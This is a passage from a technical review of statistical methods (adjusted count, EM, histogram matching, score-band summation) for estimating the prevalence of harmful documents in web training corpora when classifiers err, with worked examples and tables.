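| 30% | 1% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 60% | 20% | 2.9 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |

The standard error hardly changes as harmful documents become rarer, so it grows relative to the prevalence being estimated. For the best of these classifiers, the standard error is about 3% of the prevalence when the prevalence is 10%, and more than three times the prevalence when it is 0.1%.

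In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If one more of them had tested positive, the estimate would have been about −1%.

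A developer using the filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would need about 280,000 labelled harmless documents to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 50%, the developer would need only about 10,000. The best threshold for counting harmful documents can therefore be much higher than the best one for removing them.

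### Negative estimates for three web corpora

Studies of web corpora have published the share of pages flagged without correcting for detector errors. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The detectors flagged 4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38% of pages, which the researchers describe as similar. That agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because false alarms could make up much of each count. The third figure also depends on requiring at least three phrases from a list of hateful terms. Requiring one would have given 17.78%, and requiring ten 1.16%.

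Mendu and colleagues published enough about their classifier for us to try the correction. They ran the GPT-4o prompt described earlier on a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They don't adjust the flagged shares or report a false positive rate, so we derive the correction below from their published figures.

The 491 test pages have 167 toxic labels. If each label belongs to a different page, 324 pages are not toxic, and the prompt's precision and recall imply about 20 false alarms among them. Dividing 20 by 324 gives the false positive rate of about 6% cited earlier.

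That rate is higher than the flagged share in any of the three corpora, so every adjusted count is negative:

| | Flagged as toxic | Adjusted count, 167 toxic test pages | Adjusted count, 146 toxic test pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | −2.7% | −1.2% |
| C4 | 2.11% | −5.4% | −3.9% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | −3.0% | −1.5% |

The last column allows for pages that count under more than one kind of harm. In the corpus figures, the shares for separate harms add up to more than the total. For C4 they sum to 2.4% against a total of 2.1%, so about one label in eight is a repeat. With the same overlap, the test set would have about 146 toxic pages and the false positive rate would be 5%. The Common Crawl estimate would be positive only if fewer than about 127 test pages were toxic, and the C4 estimate only if fewer than about 75 were.

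Mendu and colleagues also mention a development set but don't state how many of the 491 pages they kept for the final test. A random split would not change the expected false positive rate, but it would make the estimate of that rate less certain. If they tested on all 491 pages and no page has two toxic labels, the C4 estimate is about three standard errors below zero. If they tested on half the pages and toxic labels overlap as much as they do in C4, it is about 1.7 standard errors below zero. The other two estimates are within about 1.6 standard errors of zero in either case, so chance could explain them more easily.

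A prevalence cannot be negative, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for these corpora. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative result means that no prevalence could have produced the flagged share with those error rates. This can happen when the validation data do not represent the population. Here the likely cause is the large number of hard negatives among the harmless test pages. Up to 211 of those pages are topical, and topical pages are much easier to mistake for toxic ones than a recipe or a shop listing is.

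The same prompt also has a very different false positive rate on another test set. On OpenAI's 1,680 short moderation texts, of which 522 are toxic, it had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless texts. Using that rate here would push the three estimates further below zero.

Treating topical pages separately gives more plausible results. Suppose all 20 false positives were among the 211 topical pages, a rate of about 9%, and the prompt never flags other harmless pages. The prompt marked 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb as topical. Subtracting the expected false positives and dividing by recall gives toxic shares of about 4.8%, 1.9% and 3.7%, respectively. But the test set may contain as few as 113 pages that are neither toxic nor topical. Even if the prompt flagged none of them, that would be compatible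 with a false positive rate of up to 2.6% on such pages, enough to account for every page flagged in C4.

### Clipping at zero

Software often replaces a negative estimate with zero. Forman keeps the adjusted count between zero and the size of the collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to find similar comments in peer reviews, sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate of 3.2%. That rate comes from three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.

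Clipping makes a failed correction look like evidence that a corpus is clean. It would give a toxic share of 0% for all three web corpora, including Common Crawl, where the prompt marked 2.2% of pages as toxic for sexual content. A reader who saw only the zeros could not tell that the test set did not fit the corpora.

Clipping negative estimates to zero also introduces bias when the error rates do carry over. Suppose a developer tests the filter from the billion-document example on 1,000 harmless documents to measure its false positive rate. The expected number of false positives is 10, but about 42% of such tests would produce 11 or more, enough to make the adjusted count negative. Over many tests, the unclipped estimate would average close to the true 0.1%. The clipped estimate would average about 0.19%, because the negative values that offset the overestimates would be replaced with zero.

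A developer should therefore publish the unclipped estimate and its standard error. A result slightly below zero is unsurprising when the test set is small and the prevalence is low, but one several standard errors below zero is evidence that the error rates do not apply to the corpus.

### When the classifier flags nothing

If the flagged share is zero, the adjusted count is −F/(R − F). For a classifier that does better than chance, this is zero or negative whatever the true prevalence.

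*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic pass-or-fail check passed all 100 test conversations, but human review of them confirmed 23 defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored the conversations, but the check did not use its scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed all of them.

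Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero count cannot bound the true rate without independent human data, which is right when the recall is unknown. If human labels had shown that the check caught at least half of defective conversations, finding no failures in 100 conversations would put the defect rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. Here the check had caught none of the 23 known defects, so its recall could be zero and the count gives no upper limit on the defect rate.

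A filter run again on its own retained corpus also flags nothing, as explained earlier. Using the benchmark's error rates there would give a prevalence of about −1.1%, but on that corpus the filter's recall and false positive rate are both zero. The developer has to apply the correction to the corpus before filtering and put the result into the earlier formula for residual prevalence, which simplifies to

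$$\text{residual prevalence} = \frac{\hat{\pi}(1-R)}{1-q}$$

If true recall in the billion-document example were 90% rather than 95%, the same flagged share would imply an only slightly higher original prevalence (0.106% instead of 0.1%), but the residual would roughly double, from 1 in 19,800 to 1 in 9,400.

### When the error rates are known only within ranges

A developer may only be able to say that recall and the false positive rate lie within certain ranges. As long as the flagged share lies between F and R, the adjusted count falls when either rate rises. The highest possible prevalence therefore comes from the lowest values of both rates, and the lowest from the highest values:

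$$\frac{q-F_{\max}}{R_{\max}-F_{\max}} \;\le\; \pi \;\le\; \frac{q-F_{\min}}{R_{\min}-F_{\min}}$$

If the highest false positive rate exceeds q, the lower bound is zero, meaning that the data cannot rule out zero harmful content, whereas a clipped estimate presents zero as the best guess.

The table applies these bounds to the billion-document example, where the filter flags 1.094% of documents.

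| Recall | False positive rate | Prevalence | Residual prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 19,800 |
| 90% to 98% | 1% | 0.097% to 0.106% | 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 9,400 |
| 95% | 0.5% to 1.05% | 0.047% to 0.63% | 1 in 42,000 to 1 in 3,100 |
| 90% to 98% | 0.5% to 1.05% | 0.045% to 0.66% | 1 in 109,000 to 1 in 1,500 |

Uncertainty about recall barely affects the estimate of original prevalence, but uncertainty of about half a percentage point in the false positive rate makes that estimate uncertain by a factor of more than ten. Both affect the estimate of the residual, which could vary by a factor of about 70 in the last row.

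These bounds assume that any recall in its range can occur with any false positive rate in its range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that when mistakes in the reference labels link the two rates, ignoring the link makes the bounds wider than necessary. Even wide bounds can be useful. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied them to early COVID-19 data and found that they contradicted some of the more extreme guesses about how far the disease had spread.

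Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use ranges to produce a single estimate instead of bounds. Their method takes a small sample with both human and classifier labels, and a much larger one with classifier labels only. It looks for the prevalence, recall and false positive rate that make all the observed labels most probable, which means maximising

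$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(\pi R) + n_{10}\log(\pi(1-R)) + n_{01}\log((1-\pi)F) \\ &+ n_{00}\log((1-\pi)(1-F)) + k_1\log q + k_0\log(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

Here n₁₀, for example, is the number of documents that humans labelled harmful but the classifier did not flag. The larger sample has k₁ flagged and k₀ unflagged documents, and q is again Rπ + F(1 − π).

The method restricts R and F to ranges that it calculates from the human-labelled sample, and these ranges narrow as more documents are labelled. By default they are 75% credible intervals, so each rate has a 75% probability of lying in its range, given the labels and a prior that treats all values as equally likely. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless documents, the range for F would be about 0.7% to 1.5%.

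Restricting the rates makes the estimate less variable but biases it if the true rates lie outside the allowed ranges. Shen and colleagues show, in a simplified version where the developer fixes both rates at single values, that a small error in F biases the estimate (1 − π)/π times as much as an equal error in R. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this factor is 999. Collecting more data does not remove the bias, so with enough labels the unrestricted version of the method does better.

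Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on a language model's unsafe answers. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods that did not divide the data into groups. Grouping items by the classifier's confidence and allowing the error rates to differ between groups reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The benefit was largest when human labels were scarce.

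The main difficulty for a web corpus is that the human-labelled documents must be a random sample of the collection being measured, not a benchmark with extra harmful examples. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about one harmful document. If the classifier flagged it, the method's default range for recall would be 35% to 94%.

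## Estimating prevalence from the whole distribution of scores

The adjusted count treats all flagged documents alike, whether they scored far above the threshold or only just reached it. Other quantification methods use the scores themselves. They start from the fact that an unlabelled corpus mixes two groups of scores, those of its harmful documents and those of its harmless ones. Write f₁(s) for the share of harmful documents that score s, f₀(s) for the share of harmless documents that do, and g(s) for the share of the whole corpus. Then

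$$g(s) = \pi f_1(s) + (1-\pi) f_0(s)$$

Prevalence is the mixing weight π. A labelled test set provides estimates of f₁ and f₀, and scoring the corpus provides g, so we can estimate prevalence by finding the π that makes πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀ match g. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) explains that the adjusted count solves this equation with only two possible scores, flagged and not flagged.

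All these methods assume prevalence shift or a slightly weaker condition, which *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) describes. Under this weaker condition, harmful documents on the web may differ from those in the test set as long as the classifier gives both groups the same distribution of scores. The same applies to harmless documents.

### Expectation-maximisation

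The odds correction needs the web prevalence as an input, but that prevalence is the average of the corrected scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), avoid this circularity by guessing the prevalence, correcting the scores, averaging them to get a better guess, and repeating. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models with unobserved quantities, which here are the documents' labels.

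For a corpus of N documents with scores s₁ to s_N, the procedure has three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi^{(0)} &= \pi_{\text{bench}} \\[4pt]
p_k^{(t)} &= \frac{\dfrac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi_{\text{bench}}}\, s_k}{\dfrac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi_{\text{bench}}}\, s_k + \dfrac{1-\pi^{(t)}}{1-\pi_{\text{bench}}}\,(1-s_k)} \\[4pt]
\pi^{(t+1)} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k^{(t)}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line sets the starting guess to the share of harmful documents in the labelled data. The second applies the odds correction, written in probabilities, to each document using the current guess. The third averages the corrected probabilities to give the next guess. The second and third lines repeat until the guess stops changing.

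Suppose a classifier calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark scores five documents at 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first three passes are:

| | Current guess | Corrected probabilities | Average, which is the next guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 50% | 0.90, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 38.0% |
| Pass 2 | 38.0% | 0.85, 0.48, 0.13, 0.06, 0.06 | 31.7% |
| Pass 3 | 31.7% | 0.81, 0.41, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 28.4% |

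The first pass changes no scores, because the guess still equals the benchmark's prevalence. After that, each lower guess lowers every probability, which lowers the next guess. The probability for the document at 0.9 falls proportionally less than the others do, and the estimate settles at 24.1%, the prevalence under which the five scores are most probable.

EM's estimate always lies between zero and one, so a developer never sees the negative values that indicate a badly matched test set. Instead, the estimate converges to zero whenever high scores are no more common in the corpus than among the benchmark's harmless documents.

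Saerens and colleagues list three assumptions: the scores are close to true probabilities for the labelled collection, each class has the same make-up in both collections, and the new collection is large. The safety classifier from Maini and colleagues would probably violate the first, because its weighted training inflates its scores, and EM would then overestimate the amount of harmful content.

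In their main test, they trained a neural network on artificial data with two equal classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases. When the true prevalence was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method, which for two classes is the adjusted count, estimated 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true prevalence of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, and the confusion-matrix method estimated 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. EM was closer on the first two, but its errors on the three datasets were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

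### Matching histograms

Another approach is to sort the scores into bins and look for the mixture of the two test-set histograms that best resembles the corpus's histogram. HDy does this using the Hellinger distance, which for two histograms p and q is

$$\mathrm{HD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

It is zero when the histograms are identical and one when they do not overlap. The table shows a worked example with three bins.

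| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | Distance from corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful test documents | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
| Harmless test documents | 94% | 5% | 1% | |
| Corpus | 85.6% | 7.5% | 6.9% | |
| Mixture with 5% harmful | 89.8% | 6.25% | 3.95% | 0.051 |
| Mixture with 10% harmful | 85.6% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 0 |
| Mixture with 20% harmful | 77.2% | 10% | 12.8% | 0.081 |

HDy would report 10%. DyS generalises HDy by letting the developer choose a different distance. KDEy, a more recent related method, replaces the bins with smooth curves, so the developer doesn't have to decide where one bin ends and the next begins.

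No mixture will fit real data exactly, but a large distance at the best fit is evidence that the test set's histograms do not apply to the corpus. The adjusted count does not provide this check, because with only two bins some mixture fits any flagged share between the false positive rate and recall.

### Black-box classifiers and more than two classes

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the adjusted count to any number of classes. Its method needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so the classifier can be biased or uncalibrated. The method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to documents of each true class.

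Extra classes can deal with the hard negatives that made the adjusted counts from Mendu and colleagues' test set negative. Suppose a classifier sorts pages into toxic, topical (such as news reports about violence) and other harmless pages:

| Classifier's label | Other harmless pages | Topical pages | Toxic pages | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmless | 97% | 10% | 5% | 88.2% |
| Topical | 2.5% | 80% | 15% | 8.95% |
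| Toxic | 0.5% | 10% | 80% | 2.85% |

Each row is an equation. In the last one, 2.85% equals 0.5% of the other harmless share plus 10% of the topical share plus 80% of the toxic share. Solving the three equations together gives 90% other harmless pages, 8% topical and 2% toxic. If the developer had merged the two harmless classes, and the test set had equal numbers of each, the false positive rate would be 5.25% and the adjusted count would be −3.2%.

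Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value under three conditions. Each class must have the same make-up in the labelled data as in the corpus, the labelled data must include every class found in the corpus, and the confusion matrix must be invertible, so that the equations have exactly one solution. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/σ², where σ measures how well the classifier separates the classes in the labelled data. For a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest class in that data, so 1/σ² is 4 with two equal classes but 10,000 if only 1% of the labelled examples are harmful. The labelled set should therefore contain many more harmful examples than a random sample of the web would.

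They also propose a test for change over time. If the make-up of each class stays the same, prevalence has changed if and only if the distribution of predicted labels has changed. Their example is a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% one week in January. An outbreak would explain the jump, but so would a new X-ray machine, and we cannot distinguish the two from the predicted labels alone.

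*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant that builds the confusion matrix from predicted probabilities instead of labels, and contrasts both versions with EM. The confusion matrix corrects a classifier's systematic errors using labelled data, whereas EM treats the classifier's outputs as true probabilities and so requires the classifier to be calibrated first.

### When the weight can be identified

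If we know both f₁ and f₀, and they differ, only one mixture weight fits the corpus's distribution of scores. The estimate may still be imprecise with finite data, but more data will improve it.

The harder case is when the developer trusts the harmful examples but not the harmless ones, which is common because no benchmark covers everything harmless on the web. We then know g and f₁ but not f₀. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains that these two distributions determine only the largest share of the corpus that could be harmful:

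$$\kappa = \inf_{S}\frac{\text{share of the corpus scoring in } S}{\text{share of harmful documents scoring in } S}$$

Here S is any range of scores that some harmful documents receive, and "inf" means the lowest value the ratio reaches or approaches. For example, if half of harmful documents and 0.2% of the whole corpus score above 0.99, at most 0.4% of the corpus can be harmful.

Any smaller prevalence fits the scores equally well. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the algebra, which amounts to moving some of the harmful-looking documents into the harmless class, whose score distribution is unknown. The total distribution of scores stays the same, so the corpus provides no evidence against the smaller prevalence.

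To get a single answer, researchers assume irreducibility, meaning that the harmless distribution contains no share of the harmful one. Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus is harmful, and that 1% of its harmless documents, perhaps news reports and textbook chapters, have the same distribution of scores as harmful documents. The largest possible weight is then 1.1%, and a method that assumes irreducibility would report eleven times the true prevalence. The method cannot distinguish these harmless documents from harmful ones using scores alone, though a person reading them could.

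The two classes can overlap and still satisfy the condition. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centres, where the harmful curve is at least as wide as the harmless one. They overlap everywhere, but far enough into one tail, the harmless share becomes negligible compared with the harmful share. It is hard to check whether a real corpus meets the condition. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) points out that irreducibility is an assumption about a hidden component, and that a finite sample can hardly establish that a class never occurs in some region.

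The largest possible weight is still useful as an upper limit because it requires no documents labeled harmless. In the billion-document example, a threshold with 50% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate would flag 0.06% of the corpus. Dividing by recall puts prevalence at no more than 0.12%, close to the true 0.1%. The limit depends on recall, so it fails if harmful documents on the web score lower than those in the test set.

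### Six methods under controlled shifts

The Amazon review experiments by González and colleagues are a good baseline for comparing these methods. The researchers tested six methods, all built on the same simple type of text classifier. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, when only the share of favourable reviews changed. Each figure averages the errors for increases and decreases of the same size.

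| | Same prevalence | 50 points apart | 90 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 3.5 | 16.7 | 47.9 |
| Average score | 11.1 | 16.1 | 44.0 |
| Adjusted count | 2.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Adjusted average score | 1.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| DyS | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| EM | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The adjusted average score applies the adjusted count's correction to average scores. The plain average does badly even when prevalence stays the same, probably because the researchers tuned each classifier to work across many prevalences, which can worsen its calibration at any one of them.

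The adjusted count was usually accurate but occasionally very wrong, mostly when 2% or 98% of the training reviews were favourable. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, recall and the false positive rate were less than 5 points apart, so the correction divided by a number close to zero.

To simulate covariate shift, the researchers varied the mix of book and electronics reviews. When they trained on one category and tested on the other, with half of the reviews favourable in both, EM's average error rose from 1.5 points to between 11.5 and 20 points, depending on which category they trained on. DyS did about as badly. The plain average score had the smallest errors, 5.5 to 6.5 points, but this depended on prevalence staying the same. When the mix of categories stayed the same and the favourable share rose from 50% to 75%, its error was 9.8 points, compared with 1.5 for EM.

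Another experiment is closer to what could happen on the web, where one kind of harmful document might spread while others do not. The researchers changed prevalence by adding or removing favourable reviews in only one category. All the methods that correct for prevalence got worse, while the two uncorrected methods appeared to improve because their errors happened to cancel. The researchers conclude that a sophisticated correction can make estimates worse, and that there is no general way to tell which type of shift has occurred.

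They also simulated concept shift by changing how many stars made a review favourable. Every method did worse the more the training and test definitions differed.

### Calibration, incremental updates and intervals

Later work has mostly improved accuracy under prevalence shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compared methods on images from ten classes. It measured the squared error in the ratio of new to old prevalence under strong shift, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration. Without calibration, EM had an error of 0.0141, compared with 0.0053 for a confusion-matrix method. After vector scaling, which rescales and shifts the classifier's output for each class, EM's error fell to 0.0009, while the confusion-matrix method's error fell only to 0.0041. A developer who cannot calibrate a classifier well may therefore do better with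 a confusion matrix.

Their own method first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the running estimate of prevalence and adding the resulting label to the count. In the same test, its error after vector scaling was 0.0008.

Igiraneza and colleagues developed Precise Quantifier, a Bayesian version of histogram matching. It estimates the two test-set histograms and the prevalence together, so its intervals account for the error in histograms estimated from a small test set. The researchers recommend bins that each hold the same number of labelled examples. When they raised all the scores without changing their order, these bins gave the same results, while bins of equal width gave larger errors and intervals that contained the true prevalence less often.

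Precise Quantifier gave narrower intervals than the methods it was compared with when the classifier was good and the labelled set was more than half the size of the unlabelled one. The advantage tended to disappear when the labelled set was relatively small, as it always will be compared with a web corpus.

*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) introduces a Bayesian version of KDEy and tests it on 42 datasets. The version that gives a single estimate had the best average rank for accuracy, 1.9 out of six methods, compared with 2.5 for EM and 4.1 for the adjusted count. The 95% intervals were less reliable. How often they contained all the class prevalences at once differed from 95% by an average of 22 percentage points, or 13 after an extra calibration step. The tests simulated pure prevalence shift, which the researchers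 say their method strongly relies on, so the intervals could be further off on a real corpus.

Damke and Hüllermeier relax that assumption for networks of linked items, such as the users of a social network. They give more weight to labelled examples from parts of the network that are common in the new data, then match score distributions as usual. A developer could similarly try giving more weight to labelled web pages that resemble the corpus, but reweighting can't correct for kinds of pages that are missing from the labelled set.

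### One harmful document in a thousand

Prevalence may be far lower in web corpora than in these experiments. The lowest nonzero prevalence in the review experiments by González and colleagues was 10%, and Igiraneza and colleagues varied prevalence in steps of one percentage point. Moreo and colleagues found that estimation becomes harder when some classes are nearly absent.

The three-bin example shows why. In its test set, 1% of harmless documents fall in the high-score bin. Suppose the true figure in the corpus is 1.1% or 0.9%, with the low-score bin making up the difference. The table gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM would converge to, for a corpus so large that sampling error in its histogram is negligible.

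| True prevalence | Estimate if the true figure is 1.1% | Estimate if it is 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 1.16% | 0.84% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in one bin matters little when 10% of the corpus is harmful. The same error can more than double the estimate or reduce it to zero when prevalence is 0.1%, and it makes up almost all of the estimate when prevalence is 0.01%.

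Errors of this size are common. Even if the test set is a perfect random sample of harmless web pages, a developer needs about 10,000 of them for a standard error of 0.1 percentage points in that bin. The developer also could not detect the problem from the quality of the fit. When the estimate is 0.26% instead of 0.1%, the best mixture matches the corpus to within about 0.04 points in every bin, which is less than the standard error of 0.2 points that the same 10,000 labels leave in the middle bin.

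The methods' default settings can also affect the estimate. By default, Precise Quantifier uses eight bins and a prior that treats all possible histograms as equally likely. With 500 harmless test documents, none of which fall in the top bin, its starting estimate would put about 0.2% of harmless documents in that bin, twice the 0.1% prevalence being estimated. The incremental method counts an item as harmful only if its corrected probability is above 50%. If the running estimate were 0.1%, a document would need a score above 0.999 on a half-harmful benchmark to be counted, so the method could miss most of the harmful documents.

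EM also converges slowly when harmful documents are rare. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five passes in their main test. In the billion-document example, the true prevalence is 0.1%. If we treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as the only two scores and start from 50%, the estimate is still 0.35% after five passes and about 0.13% after twenty. A program that stopped once the estimate moved by less than 0.1 percentage points would stop after six passes and report 0.29%.

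All these methods are more accurate when harmless documents almost never reach some range of scores, but a filter removes exactly that range. As with the adjusted count, the developer therefore has to estimate prevalence before filtering. After filtering, the test set's histograms apply only if the developer cuts them off at the same threshold, and the remaining scores separate the classes less well. In the three-bin example, a harmful document is 60 times as likely as a harmless one to land in the high bin. If the filter removes that bin, the best remaining evidence is a middle score, which is only about 15 times as likely for a harmful document as for a harmless one.

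## Using calibrated scores below the filter's threshold

The adjusted count, EM and histogram matching all assume that the corpus contains the same kinds of harmful documents as the labelled collection. Filtering breaks that assumption because it removes the harmful documents that score high and leaves the ones the classifier is worst at detecting. But filtering does not change the chance that a given document is harmful, which gives developers another way to estimate what remains.

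With X for a document's text and Y for its label, the argument goes as follows:

1. The classifier computes the score from the text alone, and the filter decides from the score alone.
2. Once we know a document's text, learning that it passed the filter therefore gives us no further evidence about whether it is harmful. P(Y | X) is the same in the retained corpus as in the original one.
3. The mix of texts does change, since everything above the threshold is gone. A new mix with the same P(Y | X) is covariate shift.
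4. The harmful documents that remain all scored low, so P(X | Y) has changed too. Error rates measured on the original harmful documents no longer apply.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves a general version of the first three steps, which covers any rule that selects items by their observable features.

Cutting off the benchmark's histograms at the threshold fixes the fourth problem for the filter's own scores, if the benchmark matched the unfiltered corpus. It does not help a developer who runs a second classifier on the retained corpus. Suppose the second classifier catches 80% of harmful documents on a benchmark, but only 30% of those the filter missed, because the filter and the classifier rely on the same obvious signs. If 50,000 harmful documents remain and there are no false positives, the classifier would flag 15,000. Dividing that by the benchmark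 rate of 80% would give an estimate of 18,750, less than half the true number.

Some pairs of classifiers flag much more of the same content than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl and compared which sentences about named people each would remove. Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier, flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective API, another toxicity classifier, flagged, but only 35.8% of those that a FastText classifier flagged. A developer therefore can't assume that a second classifier will miss the same content as the filter, or that its errors are independent of the filter's.

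### Summing over score bands

A filter with a threshold of 0.9 keeps every document that scores 0.3, so the share of those documents that is harmful is the same after filtering as before. A developer can therefore label a random sample of the unfiltered corpus, work out the rate of harm in each band of scores, and add up the bands below the threshold. If w_b is the share of the corpus in band b and h_b is the rate of harm there, then

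$$\text{residual prevalence} = \frac{\sum_{b\,<\,\text{threshold}} w_b\,h_b}{\sum_{b\,<\,\text{threshold}} w_b}$$

The calculation doesn't require a recall or false positive rate from a benchmark, and the same labelled sample can be used for any threshold that falls on the edge of a band. The shares w_b come from scoring the whole corpus, so nearly all of the sampling error is in the rates estimated from the labelled sample.

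The table applies this to a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, 90% of which are in the lowest band.

| Score | Documents | Rate of harm | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 900 million | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 60 million | 1 in 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 million | 1 in 500 | 60,000 |
| 0.9 and above (removed) | 10 million | 9% | 900,000 |

The filter leaves 81,000 harmful documents, or about 1 in 12,200. If the rate in the lowest band were 1 in 10,000 instead, that band would hold 90,000 harmful documents. The total would double to 162,000, or about 1 in 6,100, and the filter's recall would fall from 92% to 85%.

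Labelling can hardly distinguish these two cases. Suppose the developer labels 10,000 documents from the lowest band alone. The chance that none of them is harmful is 90% if the rate is 1 in 100,000 and 37% if it is 1 in 10,000. Finding none would therefore favour the lower rate by only about 2.5 to 1. It would also be compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 270,000 harmful documents in that band.

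Fitting a smooth curve to the labels can hide this uncertainty. Platt scaling, a common choice, fits an S-shaped curve that becomes a straight line when the log of the odds is plotted against the score. Extending a line through the midpoints of the two middle bands down to a score of 0.05 gives a rate of about 1 in 21,000, or about 43,000 harmful documents in the lowest band. This estimate comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve and uses no labels from that band, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise between 9,000 and 90,000.

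Developers often label equal numbers of documents from each band so that the sample includes enough high scores. This puts too few labels in the lowest-scoring bands for estimating the residual. Neyman allocation, the most efficient plan, gives each band labels in proportion to its share of the corpus times the standard deviation of its labels. Of the labels given to the three retained bands, the lowest band should get 57% if 1 in 100,000 of its documents is harmful and 80% if 1 in 10,000 is.

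*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses score bands to estimate the share of views that go to topics such as recipes or gardening. A language model labels one sample, and Pinterest reuses the resulting rate for each band across many experiments. When the researchers sampled items in proportion to views, about 80% of the sample fell in the lowest of ten bands. Sampling in proportion to views times score put at least 7% of the sample in every band. This helps Pinterest measure changes among high-scoring items, but it leaves fewer labels for the lowest band, which matters most after filtering.

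Xu and colleagues tested their estimates on two real filters, though they altered the published figures for confidentiality. One filter removed items that scored 0.10 or more for a topic. Direct labelling put the topic at 1.32% of views without the filter and 1.01% with it, so about three quarters of it remained even at this low threshold. Summing over bands gave an estimate of 0.87% with the filter, below the direct estimate's 95% interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. For the other filter, which used a threshold of 0.70 on a different topic, the band estimate of 2.78% was close to the direct estimate of 2.91%.

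In both tests, the band method overstated the filter's reduction of the topic by roughly half. Some of this could be chance, since the two methods' intervals overlap. Another possible cause is that a recommender system replaces the items a filter removes with others, which may change what the lowest band contains.

In a training pipeline, the rate of harmful content in each score band stays the same after filtering only if score alone determines which documents are removed. In the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, documents with fewer than two blocklist terms pass without a score, so some of them might have exceeded the classifier's threshold had it scored them. The developer would need to treat the unscored documents as a separate group with its own labels.

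Quality filters also change the mix of content. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one that selects for pages resembling those linked from Reddit. It kept 55% of sentences overall but 69.3% of those flagged by toxicity classifiers or word lists, which raised the flagged share by about a quarter. A developer can account for this by running the labelled sample through every other step of the pipeline and calculating the band rates from the documents that remain.

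### Calibrate-Extrapolate

The residual is easier to estimate in a corpus from which the developer has labels than in a new one. Wu and Resnick's "Calibrate-Extrapolate" framework separates these two tasks.

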